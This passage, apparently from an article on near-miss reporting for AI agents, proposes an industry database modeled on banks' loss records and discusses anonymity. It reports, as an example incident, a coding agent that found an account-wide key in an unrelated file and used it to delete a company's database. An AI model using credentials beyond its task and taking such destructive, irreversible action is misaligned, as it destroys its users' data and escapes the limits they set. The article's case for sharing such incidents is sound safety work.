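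Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses. An industry association could start one for AI agents, modeled on the banks' loss database, but it couldn't promise that a regulator would waive a penalty. Anonymity would also be harder to protect. A report about a car rental software company whose agent deleted a database in April would identify PocketOS even without naming it.

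A useful report can leave out most of that. It could state that a coding agent found a key with access to a whole account in an unrelated file, and that the hosting company's interface carried out a deletion immediately. That would be enough for another firm to search its own files for such keys and test whether it can undo a deletion.
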